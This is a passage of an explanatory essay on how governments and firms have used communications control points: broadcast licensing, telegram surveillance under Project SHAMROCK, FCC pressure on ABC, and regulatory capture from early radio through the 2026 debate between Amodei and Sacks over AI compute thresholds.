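Nielsen counts only viewing on television screens, so these figures leave out phones and computers and probably overstate broadcasting's share of all video. Even on this measure, broadcast licence conditions now apply to little more than a fifth of viewing. YouTube alone had 12.7 percent, and someone like Brinkley could start a channel there without moving to Mexico or getting the FCC's permission.

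### Unlicensed stations today

Radio licensing still has some force, although small operators ignore it every day. A transmitter that covers a neighbourhood is cheap and fits on a roof. Congress raised the penalties in 2020, and the maximum fine is now about $2.45 million, according to the FCC's *Preventing Illegal Radio Abuse Through Enforcement Act Annual Report to Congress* (2026). In the 2025 financial year the FCC confirmed six fines, including one of $2,391,097 against a broadcaster in North Miami, and proposed ten more. It admitted that unlicensed stations often stop for a while and then return.

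Higher fines do not help much if the regulator lacks the resources to catch offenders, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out about data protection. The FCC had this problem from the start. It expected the 2020 law to cost $11 million to implement, but told Congress that it had received no money to do so (FCC, 2022). By January 2026 it had hired six people under the law.

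Some operators also cannot pay, which may be why the FCC settles for much less. A broadcaster in Brockton, Massachusetts, agreed to pay $10,000 and stay off the air for twenty years, and will owe another $587,775 if he breaks the agreement. The threat of the larger penalty gives him a strong reason to stop without the FCC having to collect it first.

The FCC can now also punish landlords who knowingly allow an unlicensed station on their property. It sent 28 warning notices in the 2025 financial year. Like the British law of 1967, this puts pressure on someone who is easier to find than the broadcaster and has less reason to take the risk.

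A large commercial broadcaster could not operate like this, because it needs a permanent site and advertisers who will sign contracts, and it usually has other licences to lose. Unlicensed stations can therefore be a nuisance in Miami or Brockton without threatening the licensing of national broadcasters. This level of control is enough to keep most frequencies clear, but it would not be enough if a single small station could do very serious harm.

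### What evaders still needed

Cheap equipment mostly helped small operators, who could hide, while foreign havens allowed even a 500,000-watt station to operate in the open. How much control a government could recover depended largely on what the evader still needed from people within the government's reach. The offshore ships needed fuel, food and advertisers every week. Brinkley needed a Mexican licence, which Mexico had little reason to take away until it got something in return. A call-back company needed little except customers from the countries whose monopolies it undercut, and there were too many customers to police. Someone with a small transmitter, or a copy of an open-weight AI model, can keep operating with even less help.

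Pressure on suppliers and advertisers also works only if there is a law to enforce. Streaming services took viewers from licensed stations legally, so the FCC had no offence to pursue. Only Congress could have extended the broadcast rules to them, and it would have needed a justification other than the scarcity of frequencies.

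## How did governments misuse the control points?

A government that can enforce rules at a control point can also use it to read people's messages or punish opinions it dislikes. American officials did both. They read telegrams in secret, because anyone who knew could have complained, sued or stopped sending them. Punishing a broadcaster has more effect when other broadcasters hear about it, so officials have sometimes threatened broadcasters in public.

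### Project SHAMROCK

During the Second World War, military censors could read every telegram that entered or left the United States. The Army wanted to keep receiving foreign governments' telegrams after the war, so in August 1945 it sent two men to New York to ask the companies that carried most of them. A Senate committee under Frank Church later reconstructed what happened in its report *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans* (1976).

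An ITT official refused outright. A vice president of Western Union, which had fought the Navy over the Miami cable, agreed to help unless the Attorney General ruled it illegal. The Army's men then suggested to ITT that it would not want to be the only company holding out, and ITT's president agreed on the same condition. RCA, which the Navy had helped set up in 1919, was also willing if the Attorney General approved. The companies' lawyers all advised against taking part. The Church Committee found no proof that the Attorney General gave the assurance the executives wanted, but all three companies had joined by October.

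In 1947 the companies asked for more protection. James Forrestal, the Secretary of Defense, told ITT and RCA that they would not face prosecution, but warned that he could not bind his successors. The next year his office asked Congress to legalise the interception of foreign governments' messages. A Senate committee approved the change in a closed session, but not unanimously, and Forrestal's representative did not want a debate on the Senate floor. The proposal went no further. The companies received one more assurance in 1949 and apparently never asked for another.

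The international subsidiaries of RCA and ITT handed over virtually all their international telegrams. Western Union's international business supplied only the messages of certain foreign targets and all messages sent to one country. Employees in its New York office microfilmed these messages, and a courier collected the film at about four each morning. RCA gave the Army's staff a room for sorting paper tapes by hand.

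Staff who sorted the telegrams by hand could pick out a foreign embassy's messages from the codes in their headings, but there were far too many telegrams to search by content. This changed in the mid-1960s, when RCA and then ITT began storing messages on magnetic tape. By then the National Security Agency (NSA) was in charge of the project, and it could use a computer to select any telegram on the tapes that mentioned a name on its watch list. Other agencies supplied the names, which from 1967 included those of Americans active in the civil rights and antiwar movements, whom officials suspected of having foreign support.

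In the project's last two or three years, NSA analysts reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month. The NSA never obtained a warrant for any of them. The Church Committee concluded that this appeared to violate the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans against unreasonable searches.

The companies had agreed to share foreign governments' telegrams. The NSA never told them that it was also selecting Americans' telegrams, and they never asked, even though they were handing over nearly everything. Only a few people at each company knew about the arrangement, and they assumed that somebody had once checked that it was legal. At the NSA, the director, the deputy director and one manager were responsible for it.

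Western Union International's experience suggests that a request for documentation might have been enough to stop the project. Its executive vice president, Thomas Greenish, told a House hearing that he had learned of the microfilm machine in 1965, according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Interception of Non-Verbal Communications* (1976). Nobody at the company could explain the machine, except to say that it had been there since the war. When Greenish asked the government for documentation, an official took the machine away, so the NSA gave up a source rather than put its request in writing. NSA papers give a more complicated account, in which another executive found the machine in 1968 and some copying continued until company officials discovered it in 1972.

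SHAMROCK became public because Congress was already investigating the intelligence agencies. In May 1975 the Church Committee received papers that mentioned an NSA operation copying telegrams in New York. The Secretary of Defense ended SHAMROCK the same month. The NSA said the telegrams were no longer a valuable source and the risk of exposure had increased. It did not brief the committee in detail until September, after newspapers had published parts of the story. Church read an account of the project into the public record on 6 November, over the objections of the NSA and some of his colleagues.

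The evidence for SHAMROCK is very strong. It includes Army letters from 1945, sworn testimony from company executives and the account of the NSA deputy director who ran the project. But nobody knows how many telegrams the government read in thirty years, and the companies could find no record of what they had agreed to. The NSA found a file of relevant papers only in March 1976, when the committee was about to print its report.

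Telephone companies were not much more careful. AT&T told the House committee that it allowed national security wiretaps if the FBI director sent a letter saying they were necessary, and that it never checked whether they were. CALEA, the 1994 wiretap law, at least requires an agency to have legal authority, such as a court order.

### Fairness complaints against right-wing radio

In the early 1960s conservative preachers and commentators bought time on hundreds of mostly small radio stations. President John F. Kennedy's administration worried about their influence, especially when they attacked the nuclear test ban treaty he was trying to get through the Senate in 1963. The fairness doctrine, which required stations to air opposing views on controversial issues, gave his supporters a way to respond. That year the FCC ruled that a station that had sold time to one side could not refuse to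 air the other side because the other side was unable to pay.

Fred Friendly, a former president of CBS News, found in *The Good Guys, the Bad Guys and the First Amendment* (1976) that the Democratic National Committee then helped to organise people to monitor the programmes and demand free time to reply. During the 1964 election campaign they sent stations more than a thousand letters. Bill Ruder, who had worked in Kennedy's Commerce Department, told Friendly that the strategy was to harass right-wing broadcasters until they found it too expensive to continue.

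A small station was an easy target because it earned money from the preacher's programme but nothing from the reply, and it could end the problem by dropping the preacher.

The *Red Lion* case came out of this campaign. Fred Cook, the journalist who demanded time to reply to a radio preacher, had written a hostile book about Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president in 1964. The Democratic National Committee had bought thousands of copies, and its staff had helped Cook with a magazine article about right-wing radio. Cook said his complaint was his own idea. In its 1969 ruling, the Supreme Court did not mention his ties to the committee and treated the case as a dispute between a station and a man it had attacked.

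The organisers' actions and motives are well documented, because several of them described the campaign to Friendly and the party kept records. The campaign's effect is harder to establish. Paul Matzko, a historian, argues in *The Radio Right* (2020) that it helped to drive conservative programmes off many stations. This is plausible, but stations also dropped programmes for commercial reasons, and the organisers had reason to exaggerate their success to the party, which was paying them. The FCC may also have done nothing wrong. The doctrine let anyone complain, and most of the letters went to the stations, so a political party could use the threat of FCC action without the FCC's help.

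### Nixon and the *Washington Post*'s stations

In 1972 the *Washington Post* was investigating the Watergate burglary, and the company that published it also owned television stations. On 15 September a White House tape recorded President Richard Nixon telling his aides that the paper would have "damnable, damnable problems" because the company's television licences needed renewing.

The newspaper needed no licence, but the company's stations did. Nixon was thinking of using the stations to punish the newspaper, much as the FCC had used stations to control the networks in 1941.

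A few months later, when the licences came up for renewal, several groups applied to take over the company's stations in Jacksonville and Miami, as the law then allowed. Some of the applicants had ties to Nixon, including a man who had raised money for his campaign in Florida. The company kept both stations.

The challenges were still expensive. Katharine Graham, the *Post*'s publisher, wrote in her memoir *Personal History* (1997) that the company spent more than a million dollars on legal fees and that its share price fell by more than half. The whole stock market fell heavily in 1973 and 1974, so the challenges cannot account for all of that loss.

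The tape is strong evidence of what Nixon wanted, but it does not prove that the White House organised the applications, and no public document does either. The applicants could have acted on their own, either to please the president or because two profitable stations seemed vulnerable. The *Post* continued its Watergate reporting, so any attempt to intimidate it failed.

### The early review of ABC's licences

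President Donald Trump has made similar threats openly. He has complained about ABC's news coverage for years and particularly dislikes Jimmy Kimmel, the host of its late-night comedy show. In September 2025, FCC chairman Brendan Carr objected to Kimmel's remarks about the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. Carr said companies could take action on Kimmel or there would be "additional work for the FCC", a remark that ABC (2026) later cited in court. ABC suspended the show for several days.

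In April 2026 another of Kimmel's jokes infuriated Trump, who called for ABC to fire him. On 28 April the FCC ordered all eight stations that ABC owns, including those in New York, Los Angeles and Chicago, to apply to renew their licences within 30 days. Their next review was not due until October 2028. According to Reason's *A Federal Judge Blocks the FCC's Review of ABC's Licenses* (2026), the FCC had not used its power to order early renewals for more than half a century, and had never used it against all of a network's own stations at once.

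The FCC's *Defendants' Combined Motion to Dismiss* (2026) gives a different reason for the order. Since early 2025, the FCC had been investigating whether Disney, ABC's owner, discriminated by race or sex in hiring, pay and promotion under its diversity policies, and it considered Disney's answers incomplete. FCC rules let the agency demand an early renewal application when it considers one essential to an investigation, and courts have held that it should not renew the licence of a station that intentionally discriminates.

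In July Carr made the broader argument that broadcasters had free access to airwaves worth billions of dollars and had to serve the public interest in return, as Fortune (2026) reported. He had also opened investigations of CBS News and NBC News.

Disney sued on 18 August, arguing that the FCC could order a hearing at any moment and that ABC could meanwhile only guess which editorial decisions might bring retaliation (Tayloe, 2026, *Disney Asks Federal Court to Block FCC Early Renewal Proceeding*). The FCC replied that the stations had lost nothing, since they could keep broadcasting during the review and any later appeal. It also argued that the case was in the wrong court, because Congress had let only appeals courts review the FCC's decisions.

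On 25 November Loren AliKhan, a federal district judge in Washington, blocked the review. She found that ABC would probably succeed in showing that the FCC was retaliating against it for its speech, and wrote that "this is not a close case". NPR's *U.S. Judge rules FCC violated ABC's free speech rights to please Trump* (2026) reports that she relied heavily on Trump's and Carr's own words. She counted eleven times in two years that Trump had called for ABC to lose its licences over its editorial decisions, most recently in July 2026. She also wrote that Disney had responded to every FCC question about its diversity policies.

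The FCC's explanation is somewhat credible, because its investigation began more than a year before the order and Disney had sent its latest answers only a week before it. But by the FCC's own account, its staff did not send Disney a detailed list of what was missing from those answers until 15 May, more than two weeks after the order. An agency that mainly wanted better answers would normally have asked for them before issuing the order. It is also hard to see why an inquiry into hiring required a review of whether the stations' programmes served the public interest.

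AliKhan refused ABC's broader request that she stop the FCC from taking any action, "formal or informal", to influence the network's editorial decisions by coercion or threats. She said that ABC had not specified what those threats might be, apart from the early renewals, according to the Associated Press' *Judge blocks FCC from early license review for ABC* (2026). Carr can therefore go on criticising ABC, and the network will have to go back to court if he finds another way to pressure it.

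Her preliminary order lasts only while the case continues. The FCC called it wrong on both the facts and the law, and Carr said the agency would appeal (Butts, 2026, *FCC Chairman Carr Remains Defiant Despite Court Loss*). No higher court had ruled by early December.

Trump and Carr had made ABC's case much easier to prove. Nixon discussed the *Post*'s licences in private, and without the tape, the applicants' connections would be almost the only evidence of his intent. A more discreet official than Carr could order the same review and cite the same discrimination inquiry, leaving a judge with far less evidence.

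### Threats and delay

ABC changed its programmes before the FCC had decided anything. According to NPR, it put Kimmel's interview with James Talarico, a Democratic candidate for the Senate, on YouTube instead of television. *The View*, its daytime talk show, stopped inviting candidates in the months before the November elections. ABC also streamed a speech by Trump that its lawyers said it would not otherwise have carried. ABC had a reason to attribute these changes to pressure, since it needed to show the court that it had been harmed. *The View* was in a separate dispute with the FCC over whether it had to offer candidates equal time, which could explain why it stopped inviting them.

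Even so, its caution made financial sense, because the stations are so valuable that even a tiny risk of losing them is expensive. Suppose that ABC's eight stations are worth $3 billion in total, an invented figure, and that one interview raises the chance of losing them by one in 100,000. The expected loss is $30,000. A talk show can avoid that loss by inviting an actor instead of a politician, and will probably attract about as many viewers.

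An early review also makes a hearing much more likely. ABC could normally expect no scrutiny before 2028, and by then the anger over the joke might have faded or the FCC might have a different chairman. The order put ABC's programmes before the FCC immediately.

The process is slow and expensive, even for a station that wins. An FCC document on early renewals describes a public comment period, then a hearing before an administrative law judge that can take months or years. The losing side can appeal to the full commission and then to the courts. The FCC emphasised that the licence stays in force throughout, but a bank or potential buyer would reasonably worry that the station might lose it. ABC's lawyer compared the review to a guillotine hanging over the network, according to PBS News' *ABC and Trump's FCC battle in federal court over free speech* (2026).

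Delay also helps an agency with a weak case. If it revokes a licence, it must give reasons that a court can examine, but if it only opens a review, there may be no final decision to appeal. Under the FCC's argument about which court should hear the case, ABC would have had to wait for a decision that the FCC could postpone indefinitely. AliKhan rejected the argument that she had to wait, reasoning that a review begun as retaliation was itself unlawful.

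Companies are even more vulnerable when they need permission to do something new. A station can keep broadcasting while under review, but two companies that need the FCC's approval to merge must wait for it, and the agency can do them a lot of damage by not answering. TV Tech's *FCC Orders Early Review of ABC-Owned Broadcast Station Licenses* reports that Verizon, Paramount, Nexstar, Charter and AT&T all agreed to end their diversity programmes to get approval for mergers. Some of their executives may have wanted to end the programmes anyway. But the FCC changed employment policy across much of the industry without adopting a rule that anyone could challenge.

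### What the law says about informal pressure

Officials often pressure companies that carry, sell or insure other people's speech, because those companies have less reason to defend it than the speakers do. The Supreme Court first directly addressed this in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). Rhode Island had created a commission to protect young people from indecent books. The commission sent distributors lists of titles it found objectionable, thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them it could recommend prosecutions. A police officer then visited to ask what they had done. The main wholesaler for several paperback publishers stopped selling the listed books and returned its unsold copies.

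The commission pointed out that it had no power to ban or seize anything, and that distributors could ignore its advice. The Court rejected this argument because few people would ignore a letter that mentioned prosecution and came with a visit from the police. It held that Rhode Island had set up a system of censorship without the protections of a criminal trial. The Court also let the publishers sue, although the commission had written only to distributors. This mattered because the wholesaler had already given in and did not want to fight.

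*National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) applied the same principle to a financial regulator. Maria Vullo ran the New York agency that supervises banks and insurers. After a 2018 school shooting in Florida, she met executives of Lloyd's, the London insurance market, which had broken New York law by underwriting some policies for members of the National Rifle Association (NRA). According to the NRA, she offered to overlook other violations if Lloyd's stopped doing business with gun groups. She also published letters urging banks and insurers to consider the risks of dealing with such groups. Lloyd's and two other firms cut ties with the NRA.

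The Court ruled unanimously that, if the NRA's account was true, Vullo had violated the First Amendment. She was free to criticise the NRA and to punish insurers that broke the law, but she could not use her power over them to suppress its views. To decide whether an official has crossed that line, judges consider the wording and tone of the message, the official's power over the company, whether the company took the message as a threat, and whether it mentioned consequences. Vullo could not defend herself by pointing out that some of the insurance was illegal. By the same reasoning, the FCC could not justify its review of ABC merely by showing that Disney had discriminated, if it would not have ordered the review without its objections to ABC's programmes.

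Carr's remarks in September 2025 were closer to *Bantam Books* and *Vullo* than the later review was. He wanted ABC and the owners of local stations to act against Kimmel, and two large station groups, Nexstar and Sinclair, stopped carrying the show. Nexstar was seeking the FCC's approval for a merger at the time, but it may also have had its own objections to Kimmel. These cases are difficult because someone who loses a platform must prove that the government's threat caused the loss, and the company has a strong incentive to say that it acted freely.

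The Supreme Court took a strict view of that problem in *Murthy v. Missouri*, less than a month after *Vullo*. Officials had urged social media companies to remove false claims about Covid-19 and elections, and two states and five users sued. The Court ruled against them because they had not shown that the officials, rather than the companies' own policies, had caused the removals or were likely to cause more. The companies had begun to restrict such posts before much of the pressure started.

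AI companies now rely on the same body of law. Anthropic, for instance, has argued in court that the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk in retaliation for its speech.

Winning the constitutional argument may not bring much compensation. After the Supreme Court's decision, an appeals court ruled in 2025 that Vullo did not owe the NRA damages, because the law had not been clear enough in 2018 for her to know she was breaking it. By then the NRA had spent seven years in court, and its insurers had left in the first few months.

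## How did regulated companies turn the control points to their own advantage?

Companies, like governments, misused control points. A licence or an approved frequency keeps competitors out, so the companies that already hold one have good reason to help write the rules. Capture means that a regulator serves the firms it regulates more than the public.

### Stigler's argument

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually seek out regulation and shape it for their own benefit. An industry may prefer a limit on new companies to a government cash subsidy, because a subsidy attracts new companies that take a share of it. Stigler pointed out that the agency regulating American airlines had not let any new company start a major route network since 1938.

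Voters could stop this, but each loses very little from it. Stigler estimated that quotas on imported oil cost $5 billion or more a year, or about $25 for each American. That is too little to make most people study oil policy, but an oil company could gain millions by lobbying for the quotas. A politician who opposes ten such industries therefore makes rich enemies in each and gains the support of few voters.

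Stigler's article became the classic statement of capture theory, although Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that it never uses the phrase "regulatory capture". A critic in ProMarket, a Stigler Center publication, thinks Stigler overstated his case by saying that industries acquire regulation "as a rule". Stigler's own evidence was mixed. His theory predicted that large and urban occupations would get licensing laws earlier, but he admitted that the statistical results were not robust.

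Regulatory capture is hard to distinguish from a sound rule that happens to suit big companies, so showing who gained from a rule is not enough to prove capture. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives the example of drug testing. Proving that a drug is safe and effective is expensive, and large companies can afford it more easily than small ones, but the tests also protect patients.

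Stigler describes how, in the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and could therefore compete with the railway. A heavy truck does the same damage to the road in both cases, so protecting roads cannot explain the difference. Across all the states, however, Stigler found that weight limits were looser where roads were better and where trucks threatened railways less, so both public and private reasons seem to have mattered.

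The best evidence of regulatory capture is a feature of a rule that the rule's official purpose can't explain. It also helps to know whether the regulator had evidence for its stated reason for the rule, and whether it rejected a solution that would have been easier on newcomers.

### Western Union and the Associated Press

In 1866 Western Union absorbed its two largest rivals, which gave it control of most American telegraph traffic. The company carried news cheaply for the Associated Press (AP), a group of newspaper associations that shared reports, and in return AP agreed not to use competing telegraph companies. Newspapers outside AP had to pay far more for their news. In 1869 the journalist Henry George tried to set up an independent news service for the *San Francisco Herald*, but Western Union changed its rates and made the service unaffordable.

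Western Union could reasonably give AP some discount, because it could send one AP report to many towns at once, but that did not justify AP's promise not to use Western Union's competitors. The arrangement also gave AP's newspapers a reason to oppose a government telegraph, which Congress considered repeatedly.

The most serious accusation concerns the presidential election of 1876. William Henry Smith, who ran AP's western branch, was a friend of the Republican candidate, Rutherford Hayes, and worked for his victory. Democrats also accused Western Union of showing their telegrams to Republicans. Tim Wu's *The Master Switch* (2010) presents the episode as an example of a communications monopoly's political power. There is good evidence of Smith's partisanship but not of its effect on the result. Hayes won because a special commission voted eight to seven to award him the disputed electoral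 votes.

Telegraph companies had no federal regulator until 1910, so this was not regulatory capture in the strict sense. It shows what a company could do with a control point when nobody required it to treat customers equally.

### The radio patent pool

After the First World War, neither AT&T nor RCA could lawfully make the best vacuum tube without the other's permission. AT&T held the patent on the tube, but it also infringed an earlier patent that RCA had acquired from American Marconi. In January 1920 the Navy urged the companies to settle their differences for the public good. By the end of 1921, General Electric, RCA, AT&T, Westinghouse and United Fruit had formed a patent pool, agreeing to let one another use about 2,000 patents.

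The companies also divided up the radio business. General Electric and Westinghouse would make receivers, RCA would sell them, and AT&T would keep the business of providing radio telephony to paying customers. From 1927 RCA licensed other manufacturers to make receivers for 7.5 percent of their sales, with a minimum of $100,000 a year. Because of the minimum, a manufacturer with sales of $500,000 would have had to pay 20 percent.

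The Justice Department sued in May 1930. Under a settlement in November 1932, General Electric and Westinghouse gave up their shares in RCA, and the companies' licences to one another stopped being exclusive. RCA kept its patents and became a strong independent company.

The Federal Radio Commission (FRC) had also been lenient. The Radio Act of 1927 required it to refuse licences to any company that a court had found guilty of monopolising radio. RCA lost a private lawsuit over a clause that made other manufacturers buy its tubes, but in 1931 the FRC voted three to two that the ban did not apply.

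Leonard Reich, a historian of industrial research, argued in 1977 that the companies used patents mainly to protect their own territories. But they could not have ended the deadlock over the vacuum tube without some kind of agreement. The division of the market is much better evidence against them than the patent pool, because they could have shared the patents without dividing the market.

### Telephone mergers after 1921

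The Willis-Graham Act of 1921 let telephone companies merge if the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) approved. By 1934 the ICC had approved 271 of 274 acquisitions, according to History of Computer Communications' *Monopoly Asserted*. From 1922 to 1934, AT&T bought about 961,000 telephones from independent companies and sold about 107,000 to them, according to AT&T's own figures, reprinted in the same source.

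Congress reasoned that a single telephone system served the public better than two, and most voters agreed. Many independent companies also wanted to sell, partly because, as History of Computer Communications notes, they had lost hope of building a national rival.

The 99 percent approval rate is weak evidence against the ICC, because companies seldom apply for mergers they expect a regulator to refuse, and both buyer and seller wanted these ones. The independents' complaints are stronger evidence. Bell's purchases in 1921 alarmed these companies so much that AT&T promised the following year to buy competitors only when public convenience or its own special interests required it. The ICC had the power to protect the independents, but they had to bargain with AT&T instead.

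### The 1928 frequency plan

The FRC's General Order 40 moved nearly all American radio stations to new frequencies in November 1928. It set aside 40 of the 90 channels available to them as clear channels, each of which only one station in the country could use at night. Most other stations had to share a channel, often by broadcasting at different hours.

Robert McChesney, in *Telecommunications, Mass Media, and Democracy* (1993), reports that the number of radio stations run by colleges and universities fell from 95 in 1927 to less than half that in 1930. By S. E. Frost's count, educational institutions had received 202 licences by the end of 1936, and only 38 were still in use.

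The FRC said that farmers far from any city needed powerful stations on clear frequencies. It was right, since two distant stations on one channel can ruin each other's signal at night. It also preferred stations that offered something for everyone and thought that advertising was the only practical way to pay for them. A university station that broadcast lectures for a few hours a day therefore looked like a poor use of a channel. It could lose its best hours to a commercial station and then have to send lawyers and engineers to Washington to get them back.

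McChesney sees the plan as a victory for the commercial networks, whose engineers had helped to shape it. But many colleges closed their stations because they could not afford them, some before the FRC existed. John rejects the view, which he attributes to Coase, that broadcasters had captured the regulator. He points out that every major group with a financial stake in radio, including receiver manufacturers, wanted regulation.

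The need for clear channels does not explain why nearly all of them had to go to commercial stations. Congress shared responsibility for that outcome. In 1934 the Senate rejected, by 42 votes to 23, an amendment that would have helped the educational stations by reserving a quarter of all channels for non-profit broadcasters.

### FM radio moves up the dial

Edwin Armstrong's FM system gave much clearer sound than AM radio. The FCC allowed commercial FM from 1941, on frequencies between 42 and 50 megahertz. In June 1945 it moved FM to a band starting at 88 megahertz. About 50 stations needed new transmitters, and the roughly half a million receivers people had bought became useless.

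The FCC said that signals on the old frequencies would sometimes bounce off the upper atmosphere and interfere with distant stations. It relied heavily on Kenneth Norton, an engineer who expected the problem to worsen as sunspots increased. Armstrong and other engineers disagreed, and Norton later admitted that part of his forecast had been wrong.

Armstrong's supporters blamed RCA, which had a large AM business and wanted room for television. His biographer Lawrence Lessing popularized this account. Later historians such as Hugh Slotten have been more cautious, because the engineers did disagree and such interference does occur. The new band also had room for 100 channels instead of 40, and the FCC reserved 20 of them for educational stations.

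The move is therefore weak evidence of capture. RCA benefited from it, but so did anyone who wanted to start an FM station later. FM also grew slowly for other reasons. Many station owners repeated their AM programmes on FM, and from the late 1940s the public was more interested in buying televisions.

### Limits on cable television

Cable systems began by bringing broadcast signals to towns with poor reception. By the 1960s they could also bring in stations from distant cities, which competed with local ones. In 1966 the FCC required cable companies to carry local stations and to go through a hearing before importing distant ones into the 100 largest television markets, where most of the country's viewers lived.

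The FCC wanted to protect free local television, especially new stations with weak signals and little money. It also thought it unfair that cable companies paid nothing for the programmes they carried. These were respectable reasons, and in 1968 the Supreme Court upheld the FCC's authority over cable.

The FCC barred pay-television channels, which charged cable subscribers a separate fee, from showing many sports events and most films more than a few years old, so that they could not outbid broadcasters for them. In 1977 a federal appeals court struck down these rules because the FCC had not shown that pay channels threatened broadcasters. The judges also criticised private meetings between commissioners and industry representatives while the FCC was writing the rules. In 1979 the FCC's own economists found that cable did little harm to broadcasters, and the next year the FCC dropped its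 limits on cable systems carrying distant stations.

This is the strongest FCC case. The agency protected established companies from a new competitor for more than a decade, with little evidence for the danger it described. But it eventually studied the question and changed its mind, which a completely captured agency would not have done.

### Rules that helped newcomers

The FCC also made decisions that large companies fought hard to prevent. It ended AT&T's ban on outside equipment in the Carterfone case, let MCI into the long-distance business and made NBC sell one of its networks. John thinks historians have unfairly portrayed the early FCC as a servant of the networks. He notes that the agency's 1930s investigation of the Bell System produced thousands of pages of evidence that helped the Justice Department sue AT&T in 1949.

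Haigh, Rose and Sallet argue that lower barriers to entry protect against capture, because an open market leaves less regulation for companies to influence. Their example is letting customers keep their telephone numbers when they switch companies. They also warn that a monopoly can wait for officials to move on or lose interest.

Spectrum auctions, which began in 1994, removed another source of influence, because applicants no longer had to persuade the FCC that they deserved a frequency. But Congress exempted existing television stations from bidding for a second channel for digital broadcasts, and in 1997 the FCC began giving them these channels for free. This fits Stigler's theory very well, since a few hundred owners stood to gain a lot and hardly any voters noticed.

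### How AI companies influence policy

Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen described AI companies influencing which issues officials paid attention to, 13 mentioned direct advocacy such as lobbying, and 10 mentioned influence over academic research. The experts worried most that regulatory capture would lead to weak rules, no rules, or rules that put too much weight on some goals.

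These interviews show how informed people think influence works, but not how often it succeeds. Lobbying records don't show that either. *MIT Technology Review* reported that 648 companies lobbied the US government on AI in 2024, up from 458 the year before, but many of them wanted different things.

A company can also ask for one thing in public and another in private. In 2023 TIME reported that OpenAI had urged European officials not to treat general-purpose systems such as its GPT-3 model as inherently high-risk, while its chief executive, Sam Altman, was calling for regulation around the world. These positions can be consistent, since a company can want some rules and not others, but the difference between them is a good reason to judge companies by the wording they propose rather than by their speeches.

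### Amodei and Sacks

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had been asking for stricter rules for months. In June he called for mandatory tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he proposed a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the most advanced development.

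Deutscher (2026) explains in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* that the auditor could be a federal agency or a government-licensed organisation. The government could block models that became more capable without becoming safer. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called this "regulatory capture". *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his main argument, that large AI companies can absorb the fixed costs of audits and assessments but developers of small custom models cannot. Tom Wheeler, a former FCC chairman, has raised a similar concern about AI licences.

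Sacks's best evidence is the proposed threshold. In October he criticised a bill, which he said Anthropic had written, that would classify a model as frontier AI if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). He thought some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. The leading models now take about 10²⁷, or 100 times as many, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

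Fixed compliance costs add proportionally more to the cost of a smaller model. As a rough calculation, suppose a rented chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second and costs $2 an hour. Training a model with 10²⁵ calculations takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs about $14 million, which a well-funded startup can afford. A model with 10²⁷ calculations costs about $1.4 billion. If the required assessments and audits cost $3 million, they add about 21 percent to the cost of the smaller model and 0.2 percent to that of the larger one. As chips get cheaper, a fixed compute threshold will also cover smaller and smaller companies.

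The threshold poses less of a risk to the small custom models that Sacks mentions. Most companies make these by adapting an existing model, which takes far fewer than 10²⁵ calculations. The threshold would affect these adapted models only if the law also counted the calculations that went into the original model.

Amodei's best argument is that a company that slows down alone falls behind its competitors, so only a law can make everyone take the same precautions. Some of his proposals would also hurt Anthropic. A compulsory wait between models would hurt the leading companies most, because it would give others time to catch up. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and does not want companies to escape liability for harm just because they followed the federal rules. An industry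 that writes rules for its own benefit usually asks for protection from both stricter state laws and liability. Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

Critics of Anthropic still have reason to be suspicious. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company is winning the race it wants to slow down and is preparing to sell shares to the public. ABC News (2026) reports in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* that it is developing AI twice as fast as last year. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, thinks "capture" is the wrong word because the companies are creating the regulations themselves, but companies creating their own regulations is very close to what Stigler described.

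Sacks prefers product liability, under which people harmed by a product can sue its maker, to government approval (Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). This would spare small companies the cost of audits, but it works only after harm has occurred, and even a large company could not pay for a catastrophe. His position also suits investors in startups, so his motives are as open to question as Amodei's.

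Several large AI companies support new rules, but that doesn't show whether AI is very dangerous or the companies want to keep competitors out, because they would support the rules in either case. The wording of a law would be better evidence. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10²⁶ calculations and reserves its strictest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. If Anthropic accepted a similar revenue test, or a threshold that rose with the most advanced models, Sacks's main objection would be much weaker. If it insisted on 10²⁵ but could not name a danger that begins at that level, the threshold would look like the Texas truck limit.

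A low threshold could serve the public if smaller models are dangerous. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about models that anyone can download and modify. Independent tests could show whether models trained with around 10²⁵ calculations give real help with, say, making a biological weapon. After a law took effect, researchers could also compare how many new companies trained models just above the threshold and just below it. A sharp drop above it would show that the rules kept companies out, but Congress would still need the safety tests to judge whether the danger justified keeping them out.

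## Can AI chips serve as a control point?

A law that applies to models using more than a certain number of calculations, like the bill David Sacks criticised, works only if the government can find out who is doing the calculations. All of these calculations run on chips, and very few companies can make the best chips.

### From ASML to Nvidia

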